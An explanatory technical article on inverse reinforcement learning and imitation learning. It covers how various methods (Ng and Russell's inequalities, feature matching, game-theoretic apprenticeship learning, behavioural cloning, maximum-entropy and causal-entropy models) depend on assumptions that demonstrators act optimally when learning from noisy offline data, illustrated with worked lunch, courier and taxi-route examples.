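# Optimality assumptions about demonstrators in inverse reinforcement learning from noisy offline data

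## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and in what ways is its data imperfect?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods that infer what a person, animal or machine wants from a record of what it did. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation to represent the wants of the demonstrator, the person or system whose behaviour the data records. Optimality matters because if demonstrators always do what serves them best, their actions show their priorities. Real records rarely meet that standard. People make mistakes, misjudge situations, learn as they go and respond to things the record leaves out. The data is often also offline, meaning a fixed set of records, with no chance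 to question the demonstrator or try actions in the environment.

### The decision process

Most of this work describes behaviour with a Markov decision process, a model of someone who acts repeatedly in an uncertain world. An office worker going out to find lunch is a simple example. Her *state* is whatever matters for what happens next, here the corner where she is standing. Her *actions* are to walk a block or to enter a shop. *Transition probabilities*, written P(s′|s, a), give the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. A blocked pavement might sometimes leave her where she was, but the calculations below ignore this. The *reward function* R(s, a) measures how much she values taking action a in state s. Suppose she gets a reward of −1 for each block she walks, 6 for a doughnut from the shop next door, and 10 for a meal at a vegetarian café two blocks away. A *discount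 factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ.

A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its long-run *value* from state s is the expected discounted total:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The *Q-function*, Q^π(s, a), is the same total when she takes action a first and follows π afterwards. An *optimal policy* has the highest attainable value from every state. It takes only actions with the highest optimal Q-value, which satisfies

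Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) · max Q\*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. With γ = 0.9, the doughnut is worth 6 at once, while the walk to the café is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. An optimal office worker walks to the café.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each pair of state and action. For the café policy, the first block of walking gets a share of 0.1, the second 0.09, and entering the café 0.081. The rest falls on the time after lunch, when nothing more happens. Multiplying each share by its reward, adding the results, and dividing by 1 − γ gives the policy's value of 6.2. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value under every reward function.

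### From actions to wants

Reinforcement learning computes a good policy from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) formally defines the inputs as a decision process without its reward and a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and the output as the reward function that best explains the trajectories. Imitation learning starts from the same trajectories but aims to recover the demonstrator's policy. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a rule that predicts the action from the state, much like fitting a classifier.

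Inferring a reward, unlike fitting such a rule, requires a view of why the demonstrator acted. Suppose the record shows the office worker buying the doughnut. She may value it at more than 6.2. Or her discount factor may be 0.8, which makes the walk to the café worth only 4.6, less than the doughnut, even though she rates the café meal itself far higher. She may think the café is shut, or she may have meant to walk past the doughnut shop and gone in absent-mindedly. All of these explanations fit the same action, but they imply different things about what she wants.

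A *behavioural model* is an assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so that an algorithm can search for the reward whose predicted policy matches the data. According to Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the three dominant models are optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. The last two make better actions more likely but not certain. Skalse and Abate expect every model of human behaviour, except perhaps in narrow domains, to suffer from some *misspecification*, a difference between the model and the process that produced the data.

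Even a correct model would leave some ambiguity. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the problem as inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions can have the same optimal policy. Arora and Doshi give the extreme case of an all-zero reward, which is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

### Copying behaviour and recovering the reward

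Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. One is imitation, where the accuracy of the inferred reward matters only insofar as it helps produce good behaviour. The other is understanding the demonstrator's preferences, where the reward itself is the goal.

When the purpose is imitation, inverse reinforcement learning can work without recovering the true reward or assuming that the demonstrator is optimal. An early paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), considers tasks such as highway driving, where a driver trades off features like speed, following distance and choice of lane. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. A policy that accumulates nearly the same discounted amount of each feature as the demonstrator therefore earns nearly the same total reward, whatever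 the weights are. The algorithm looks for such a policy, and its guarantee needs only a demonstrator who is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise the reward. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may never find the true weights. The guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, so records of a mediocre driver guarantee only a mediocre policy.

Recovering the reward is harder than predicting behaviour because a reward has to support conclusions that the recorded behaviour does not contain. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a daily smoker who wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model can predict the smoking very well and still get the smoker's values wrong. Such a model is fine for simulating smokers realistically but nearly useless for building a helpful assistant.

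The same need arises when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the machine learning methods with a branch of economics that infers preferences from choices over time. One example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been very high and has varied little. A summary of past behaviour could hardly predict the effect of a large cut, so economists estimated car owners' preferences and computed what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. In a robotics example, a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned by matching a demonstrator's occupancy measure failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. An ant trained on an inferred reward found a new way to crawl.

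In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans discuss another use of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to learn human values so that powerful AI systems can act on them. Stuart Russell in particular has proposed this. The inferred reward would then guide behaviour very different from anything the demonstrators did, and an error in it would matter more than an error in predicting their next action.

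### Kinds of imperfection in recorded data

**Random slips** are the mildest fault. The office worker is reading her phone and turns left instead of right, and on another day she might just as easily make the opposite mistake. But apparent randomness isn't always error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually treat it as the optimal response to something the demonstrator saw and the data omits, such as rain on the way to the café. Machine learning researchers more often build the randomness into the policy itself, though the two approaches can produce the same formulas.

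**Systematic bias** pushes choices in a consistent direction. One source is false belief. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, and an algorithm that assumes the walker knew infers that they wanted a stroll. Another source is short-sightedness. Evans and colleagues modelled people who weight a reward at delay d by something like 1/(1 + d), so that a nearby temptation can overturn an earlier plan. They constructed three episodes in which a person ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. A model without this inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

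Limited foresight also shows up in data from real people. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, replaced the usual assumption of unlimited planning with a planning depth that varies from state to state. On held-out episodes, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 54.9% to 64.7% in a road-crossing game with 52 participants, and from 62.9% to 71.8% in a highway game with 47 participants. These gains are sizeable, but as in the smoker example, better prediction does not prove that the inferred reward is closer to the true one.

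**Mixed skill** arises when a dataset pools many people. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, give the example of electric-vehicle driving data, in which drivers vary widely in ability and are not labeled by skill. They give each demonstrator an unknown expertise level, the probability that a recorded action came from the optimal policy, and estimate it along with the quality of individual actions. This is more flexible than treating everyone as an expert, but it still assumes that all demonstrators draw their poor actions from one shared suboptimal policy, even though timid and reckless drivers make different kinds of mistakes.

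Skill can also change over time within one person. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe a viewer who tries many film genres before discovering a liking for thrillers. The early choices are exploration, and a method that treats them as settled taste will get the viewer's preferences wrong. They also proved a limit on what an observer can learn when all they know is that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero. The observer can learn the best choice by guessing whatever the viewer picked last, but no algorithm can guarantee a good estimate of the full reward. For example, the choices of a viewer who settles on thrillers may not show whether they prefer comedies to westerns.

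**Misrecorded states or actions** are recording errors, which can occur however competent the demonstrator is. Arora and Doshi's formal definition assumes perfectly observed trajectories, but video rarely provides them. Steinhardt and Evans imagine footage of two pilots in a cockpit, where software could easily miss actions such as a nudge of the controls or a nod to the co-pilot. A wrong list of *available* actions causes similar problems. If an algorithm treats an unavailable action as available, it may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. The data can also be *contaminated*, meaning that some records come from a different process, as when a child uses a parent's film account for a weekend.

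**Missing coverage** means the dataset lacks states or actions that the inference needs. Online logs may show a student reading course notes for months but omit the exam and the job that motivated the reading. Skilled demonstrators can make the gaps worse. Cevher (2025), in the lecture *Imitation Learning*, describes ALVINN, a neural network from 1989 that steered a vehicle. Such a network will sometimes stray from the centre of the road and have to steer back, but demonstrations from a driver who never strays don't include that correction.

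**Sampling error** remains even in otherwise perfect data, because a finite set of records only approximates the demonstrator's policy. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds with (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ) trajectories, where k is the number of features, γ the discount factor, ε the permitted loss and δ the probability of failure. With 10 features, γ = 0.9, a permitted loss of 1 (where the largest possible total is 10) and 95% confidence, this is about 12,000 trajectories. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer may be enough.

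Researchers describe data with any of these faults as "noisy", but more data reduces the errors from some of the faults and reinforces the errors from others. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. An algorithm that assumed optimal choice plus random slips assigned a higher probability, with each day of waiting, to the person not caring about the task. After six days that probability was very high. An algorithm that allowed for procrastination never reached that conclusion.

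| Fault | Effect of more records of the same kind | What the analysis needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random slips | Errors average out, if the noise model is right | A choice rule that permits mistakes |
| Systematic bias | Confidence in a wrong reward can grow | A model of the false belief or planning fault |
| Mixed skill | The estimate settles on a blend of people | A separate estimate of each person's skill |
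| Changing skill | Later records help more than early ones | A model of learning, or weights that depend on time |
| Misrecording | Only unsystematic errors average out | A model of how the records came about |
| Missing coverage | The gap stays | Records from elsewhere, or an assumption to fill it |
| Sampling error | It shrinks | More records and an honest margin of error |

A method that handles one kind of imperfection can fail on another. Pan and colleagues note that one earlier method estimates each demonstrator's expertise but treats poor actions as uniformly random. It can discount a driver who makes random errors, but it cannot represent one who consistently brakes too late.

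### What to ask of an assumption

Any assumption about how the demonstrator chose raises three questions: what can we infer if it is true, what goes wrong if it is false, and can we tell from the data that it is false?

Suppose the office worker is optimal with γ = 0.9 and the café meal is worth 10 to her. We would then infer from her buying the doughnut that she values it at 6.2 or more. But if her discount factor is really 0.8, she would have bought the doughnut even if it were worth only 5 to her, so the conclusion is wrong. The mistake doesn't matter if we only want to predict her next lunch.

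Good predictions of the recorded behaviour are weak evidence that a model's assumptions about the demonstrator are correct. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on dull work to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys dull work predicts 99% of the days correctly. If the reward is unrestricted, the all-zero reward fits every dataset under the optimality model. Under maximum causal entropy, as Rawat and Rust point out, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability in that state reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly, even if that policy was poor. The records can contradict the optimality assumption only if something is added, such as a limit on what the reward may depend on, or the same person's behaviour in a second environment.

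## Which imitation methods need the demonstrator to be optimal?

The earliest inverse reinforcement learning algorithms aim to recover the reward, and they require every observed action to be optimal. Methods that only aim to copy behaviour can mostly drop that requirement, but instead they make assumptions about what the reward depends on or what the learner can do.

### Rewards that make the observed policy optimal

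In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start from a fully known policy and characterise the rewards that would make it optimal. In the simplest case the reward depends only on the state, so it is a list R with one number per state. Let P_π hold the transition probabilities under the demonstrator's own actions, and P_a those under some other action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every a and in every state,

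(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list of long-run values under the demonstrator's policy. So each inequality compares the value of where the demonstrator's action leads with the value of where a would lead, and requires the first to be at least as large.

Take a version of the lunch example with rewards attached to places. From the first corner the office worker can enter the doughnut shop or walk to a second corner, where she can enter the café or turn back. After lunch the reward is zero. If she always goes to the café and γ = 0.9, the inequalities are

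R(second corner) + 0.9 · R(café) ≥ R(doughnut shop)

R(café) ≥ R(first corner) + 0.9 · R(second corner) + 0.81 · R(café)

The all-zero reward satisfies both conditions, since 0 ≥ 0. So does a reward of 10 for the café and zero elsewhere, or −10 for the doughnut shop and zero elsewhere, so she may love the café or just hate doughnuts.

Ng and Russell choose among the candidate rewards with two rules of thumb, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. One favours rewards that put a wide gap between the demonstrator's action and the next best one. The other favours small rewards that are zero in most states. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting problem as a linear programme that maximises the sum of the gaps over all states, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, subject to the inequalities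 and a cap on the size of any reward. Without the cap, scaling up the rewards would widen the gaps without limit.

In the lunch example the sum of the gaps comes to

1.09 · R(café) + 0.1 · R(second corner) − R(first corner) − R(doughnut shop).

With a cap of 10 and λ = 1.05, the programme gives the café a reward of 10 and everything else zero. With λ = 0.5 it also gives −10 to the doughnut shop and −10 to the first corner. With λ = 1.2 it returns the all-zero reward. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the analyst cannot use it to choose λ.

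The inequalities also don't allow for mistakes. Suppose the office worker walks to the café on 99 days and goes to the doughnut shop by mistake on one. If every recorded action has to be optimal, the two choices must be equally good, so the first inequality becomes an equation and the one mistake counts as much as the 99 café visits.

Habitual behaviour can be just as misleading. If someone always stays in whichever of two rooms they are in, their behaviour is optimal only if each room is at least as good as the other, so the only rewards that fit are equal ones. Komanduru and Honorio classify such cases geometrically. In the worst of them, the observed policy is optimal only under a reward that is the same everywhere. Ng and Russell listed suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later research, according to The Gradient.

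### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng avoid the difficulty because they aim only to match the demonstrator's performance. Their weighted sum of features can be written R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the k features of the state, each between 0 and 1, and w lists the weights. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that it accumulates:

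μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π ]

The value of the policy is then w·μ(π). The algorithm estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, from the recorded trajectories and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a length (Euclidean norm) of at most 1, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
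3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2 is a guess at the reward, and step 4 is ordinary reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a number of rounds of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)). At that point some mixture of the collected policies, with one drawn at random at the start of each run, has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. If μ̃ denotes the mixture's feature expectations and w\* the true weights, the performance guarantee takes one line:

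|w\*·μ̃ − w\*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w\*‖ · ‖μ̃ − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 · ε

The bound on the loss depends on the true reward weights only through their length, and it doesn't depend on the demonstrator's skill. The important assumption is that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. If this doesn't hold exactly, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest discrepancy between the true reward and the weighted sum.

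The method can copy an imperfect demonstrator because it mixes policies. Each policy computed in step 4 is optimal for some reward, and a careless person may resemble none of them. Suppose the office worker absent-mindedly ends up in the doughnut shop on 30% of days, and a doughnut is worth only 2 to her. Going to the café is worth 6.2, as before, so she averages 0.7 × 6.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.94. A mixture that goes to the café 70% of the time and to the doughnut shop 30% of the time matches her features exactly, so it also averages 4.94, which is 1.26 less than always going to the café. Many policies may match the same features, and maximum-entropy methods choose the most random of them, but every exact match has the same value.

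Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on two-minute demonstrations of five driving styles in a simulator. In the "nasty" style, the demonstrator hit as many cars as possible. This demonstrator spent 11.7% of the time in collisions, and the learned policy spent 13.3%. Another demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The collision rates were similar here too, at 6.0% for the demonstrator and 5.4% for the learned policy, but the learned reward gave collisions a small positive weight, although this driver was supposed to be indifferent to them. This error does little harm to the imitation, but it misrepresents what the driver wanted.

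### Doing better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learner does almost as well as the demonstrator, "but also almost as badly". Their method removes this upper limit on the learner's performance by adding one assumption, that the designer knows the sign of every feature's weight. The designer defines the features so that more of each is better, for example by scoring ½ for avoiding contact with another car and 0 for a collision. The weights are then non-negative and sum to 1.

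Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst beside the demonstrator. The learner's best guaranteed advantage is

v\* = max over policies of min over weights of [ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ],

where the policies include random mixtures. This is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem the result is the same if the opponent moves first, and for any fixed weights the optimal policy is at least as good as the demonstrator's. The learned policy is worth at least the demonstrator's value plus v\*, minus a small error.

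The sign assumption matters when v\* is positive. Since the weights are non-negative, the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator. So v\* is positive exactly when some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature. If the designer is unsure of the signs, Syed and Schapire recommend including each feature along with its negative. The opponent can then penalise any difference from the demonstrator in either direction, so v\* falls to zero and the method goes back to copying the demonstrator.

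They tried this with a driver who went slowly and aimed for other cars and the grass:

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, which suggests that the improvement came from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad, and that the demonstrations added little or nothing. If this driver actually wanted to hit cars, the learned policy would be terrible by the driver's own standards. Knowing the signs also doesn't help with mistaken trade-offs. If café meals and doughnuts both count as good, skipping the doughnuts means having less of one good feature, so v\* stays at zero for the absent-minded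 office worker.

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, let the designer supply a rough guess at the whole reward. They look for a reward close to the guess, together with a policy that is optimal for that reward and does at least as well on it as the demonstrator. The method also works with a suboptimal demonstrator. But the guess helps determine the reward, so an error in the guess can carry over into the result.

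### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning only predicts the demonstrator's actions, so it needs no theory of what the demonstrator wants. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) describe the demonstrator's policy as "an arbitrary policy" and do not assume it is optimal. Their main assumption is *realizability*, which means that the set of policies the learner can represent (its policy class) contains the demonstrator's policy.

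Early analyses suggested that cloning does badly on long tasks, because one error can lead to unfamiliar states and further errors. In the worst case the loss grows with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues studied cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the recorded actions. For a deterministic demonstrator, and a learner that uses the same rule at every step, they proved a bound of order

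H · log|Π| / n,

where H is the number of steps, |Π| the number of policies in the class and n the number of trajectories. The loss then grows only in proportion to the task's length. This is still a loss relative to the demonstrator, so a poor demonstrator with a simple policy is as easy to copy as a good one.

Suppose the data mixes good and bad demonstrators, with half the records from people who always walk to the café, worth 6.2, and half from people who always buy the doughnut, worth 2. Cloning with the logarithmic loss produces a policy that does each half the time and earns 4.1 on average. The same holds for longer tasks. An average of several people's occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, and by a standard result that Junca and Leiva restate, every occupancy measure corresponds to a policy whose action probabilities are the shares of each action in each state. So with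 unlimited records, suitably weighted for discounting, and a policy class that contains the pooled policy, cloning earns exactly the group's average under any reward.

The mixture can still vary a lot from state to state. For example, if only bad drivers end up on the verge, the learner has only their actions to imitate there.

A learner that can represent only deterministic policies instead takes the most common action in each state. It would not copy the office worker's occasional slips, which occur 30% of the time, so it would achieve 6.2 instead of her 4.94. But if a poor action is a habit, appearing in 70% of the records for some state, the learner takes that action every time.

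More data can't make up for a policy class that is too narrow. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, a simulated agent moved around a 128 by 128 grid. Two of the simpler methods they compared had to use a single rule for each 16 by 16 block, and they never reached the demonstrator's performance because the demonstrator moved differently in different parts of a block.

### When exact copying is impossible

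Realizability often fails for physical reasons. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, mention self-driving cars that cannot recognise hand gestures at a junction as a human driver can, and humanoid robots whose bodies differ from ours. They call this misspecification, but they mean a limit on what the learner can do, not a wrong model of how the demonstrator chooses. Such a learner must make some mistakes, and the recorded actions alone don't show which ones do little harm.

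Matching features can fail here too. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. The step that looks for differences between them may produce the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A learner trained on that rule tries to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the human's score in another way. Christiano suggests having the human demonstrate again without collecting stars, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset.

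Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that imitation without realizability is possible in principle. If the environment is known, a method that compares every pair of available policies can find a policy whose loss is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest achievable mismatch in occupancy measures, plus sampling error. But such comparisons are not feasible for neural networks, and without further assumptions, any method may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with task length.

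Their practical algorithm assumes that, in the states the demonstrator visits, the policy class always contains an improvement nearly as good as the best possible one. If it falls short by at most ε_Π, the resulting loss is at most H · ε_Π. The learner doesn't have to reproduce the demonstrator's actions, but it must practise in the environment. In one experiment, a barrier across the demonstrator's route through a maze forced the learner to find another way. Only their method, which started its attempts from states the learner could reach, solved this version by practice. Behavioural cloning did consistently badly, both in the mazes and when the learner's limbs differed from the demonstrator's. However, the starting states in the main experiments came from the best policy the learner could carry out, and real projects will rarely have data that good.

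The prospects are worse when the learner cannot practise. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) covers both imitation and language modelling, and suggests that an efficient general method is unlikely to avoid an error factor that grows with sequence length. This is a worst-case result, so extra structure can help. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) drops realizability and instead assumes that the learner can represent the Q-function of every policy in the environment. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitation when the environment's dynamics change. Its guarantee weakens gradually as it becomes more likely that even the best available policy departs from the demonstrator's at some point in a trajectory.

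All of these results measure loss against the demonstrator's own performance, so none of them requires the demonstrator to be optimal.

| Method | Aim | Demonstrator must be optimal? | Other main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ng and Russell's inequalities | Recover a reward | Yes, in every observed state | Known environment; a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit |
| Abbeel and Ng's feature matching | Copy performance | No | Reward is a weighted sum of known features; learner can match them |
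| Syed and Schapire's game | Match or beat the demonstrator | No | As above, plus the correct sign for every weight |
| Junca and Leiva's method | Learn a policy and a plausible reward | No | A reasonable first guess at the reward |
| Behavioural cloning | Copy actions | No | Policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, or the pooled policy of a group |
| Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' method | Perform well when exact copying is impossible | No | Practice in the environment; a policy class with good enough improvements |

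## What kind of noise do maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods assume?

Suppose a courier's log records 100 trips between the same two places, 73 by a fast road and 27 by a scenic one. Most people would guess that the courier prefers the fast road but doesn't always take it. Requiring every recorded choice to be optimal would rule this out, because the courier would then have to be indifferent between the roads. Maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods allow for such a preference and estimate how strong it is by assuming a fixed relation between how much better an option is and how often the demonstrator picks it. This relation is usually exponential, and researchers have arrived at it through quite different arguments.

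### The maximum-entropy argument

Many mixtures of behaviour produce the same feature totals, so Abbeel and Ng's feature matching does not single one out. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses among them using a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to pick the probability distribution with the most entropy among all those that fit the known facts. The entropy of a distribution P over paths ζ is −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ). It is zero when one path is certain and largest when all paths are equally likely, so the principle picks the distribution that adds the least information beyond what the data requires.

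Suppose the courier also serves an address with three routes, which take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and the average trip takes 16 minutes. The courier might be taking the shortest route 70% of the time and the longest 30%, or the shortest 40% and the middle one 60%. Of all the distributions with that average, the one with the most entropy gives the routes probabilities of 55.4%, 29.2% and 15.4%, from shortest to longest. Each extra ten minutes multiplies a route's probability by the same factor, about 0.53.

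The constant factor follows from the mathematics. Let f_ζ be the feature totals of path ζ, and f̃ their average in the data. We maximise entropy subject to Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier, a number that measures how strongly the constraint binds: θ for the features and c for the total probability. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is zero:

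−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + c = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f_ζ).

If the reward is a weighted sum of features and we read θ as the weights, then θ·f_ζ is the path's total reward. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7. In the three-route example, θ is −0.64 per ten minutes.

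To find θ, the algorithm maximises the average log probability of the recorded paths, L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's own expected feature total, so

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ,

the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. For the courier's two roads, one feature is enough, with the value 1 for the fast road and 0 for the scenic road. At θ = 0 the model predicts the fast road half the time. The gradient is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23, so θ rises. At θ = 0.5 the prediction is 62% and the gradient has shrunk to 0.11. The search stops at θ = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99, where the prediction is 73%. When actions have certain outcomes L has no false peaks, so the search can't get stuck at a poor answer.

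The exponential form comes from the analyst's decision to assume nothing beyond the feature totals, not from an assumption that the courier makes mistakes. The solution matches the courier's feature totals, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, so someone who only wants to copy the courier's performance doesn't need the courier's choices to follow the formula. But 0.99 measures the courier's preference only if a courier with that preference would in fact take the scenic road on 27% of trips.

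### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours of driving. Their map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. They described each route by 22 features, which counted the miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. They split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too roundabout or too noisy. A fifth of the rest served for training, and 7,403 trips for testing. Given a start and a destination, each model had to predict the route:

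| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of distance | Average log probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann choice, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann choice, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-margin method searches for a reward under which the recorded route scores clearly higher than every alternative, and it has no model of noise. Bayesian methods use the Boltzmann choice rule.

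The maximum-entropy model's 78.79% is the share of distance it matched, although Rawat and Rust summarise the result as predicting nearly 80% of paths correctly. On 47% of trips, more than a tenth of the distance didn't match. The model matched about one percentage point more of the distance than Boltzmann choice did. The difference in log probability is more impressive, since the maximum-entropy model made the recorded routes about 2.9 times as probable by geometric mean.

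In the follow-up paper *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion to the first model. The share of distance matched rose to 82.6%, and the share of trips with at least a 90% match rose to 61.0%. The fastest-route baseline stayed at about 72%. So some of what had looked like noise was probably drivers responding sensibly to conditions that the first model left out.

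The study is good evidence that the method predicts routes but weaker evidence about noise, because the researchers removed the noisiest trips beforehand and fitted a single reward to all 25 drivers. Rawat and Rust describe a later Google Maps project that used the same approach to fit a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

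### Random outcomes and causal entropy

The taxi model treats the road network as deterministic, so a driver who turns left always ends up on the left-hand road. For environments with random outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplied each path's exponential weight by the probability of its transitions, an approximation that can be badly inaccurate.

Suppose the courier can take a safe road with a reward of 0, or gamble on a ferry. The ferry has a 10% chance of arriving early, worth 5, and a 90% chance of arriving very late, worth −5, so its expected reward is −4. But the path model averages the exponentials of the rewards, which gives the ferry a weight of 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 14.8, against 1 for the safe road, so it predicts that the courier takes the ferry 94% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) attributes this error to unrealistic optimism, because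 the model predicts choices as if the agent had some control over chance.

The error carries over into the inferred reward. Suppose a sensible courier takes the ferry on only 1.8% of trips, and we already know the value of arriving late. To explain such rare use, the path model must assign early arrival a value of −2.1 instead of 5, which would mean that the courier dislikes being early.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, trace the problem to information. A person choosing the ferry doesn't yet know whether it will be late, so the outcome can't influence the choice. They therefore maximise the *causal entropy*, which adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the demonstrator could have seen by then:

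H(π) = E[ −log π(a₀|s₀) − log π(a₁|s₁) − … ]

Randomness in the environment no longer counts towards the total. With a discount factor γ and an inverse temperature β, the solution satisfies the *soft Bellman equations*:

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) · V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q_soft(s, a))

π(a|s) = exp(β · [Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)])

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. These are the ordinary equations for optimal values, except that a smooth function replaces the maximum. If two actions have values 1 and 0, the maximum is 1, while the smooth version gives 1.31 when β = 1 and almost exactly 1 when β = 10. The difference comes from a bonus for giving both actions some probability. The policy is optimal for someone who receives, at each step, the ordinary reward plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice.

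The causal model averages over the possible outcomes before applying the exponential, whereas the path model averages the exponentials. The ferry is therefore worth −4, and with β = 1 the causal model predicts that the courier takes it 1.8% of the time. The two models agree when outcomes are certain. In the causal model, the gradient is still the observed features minus the expected ones, and every local optimum of the fitting problem is still a global one.

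Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case logarithmic loss of its predictions across all ways of behaving that produce the observed feature totals. This is a strong reason to use it for prediction when we know little else, but it doesn't show that the fitted weights are what the demonstrator wanted.

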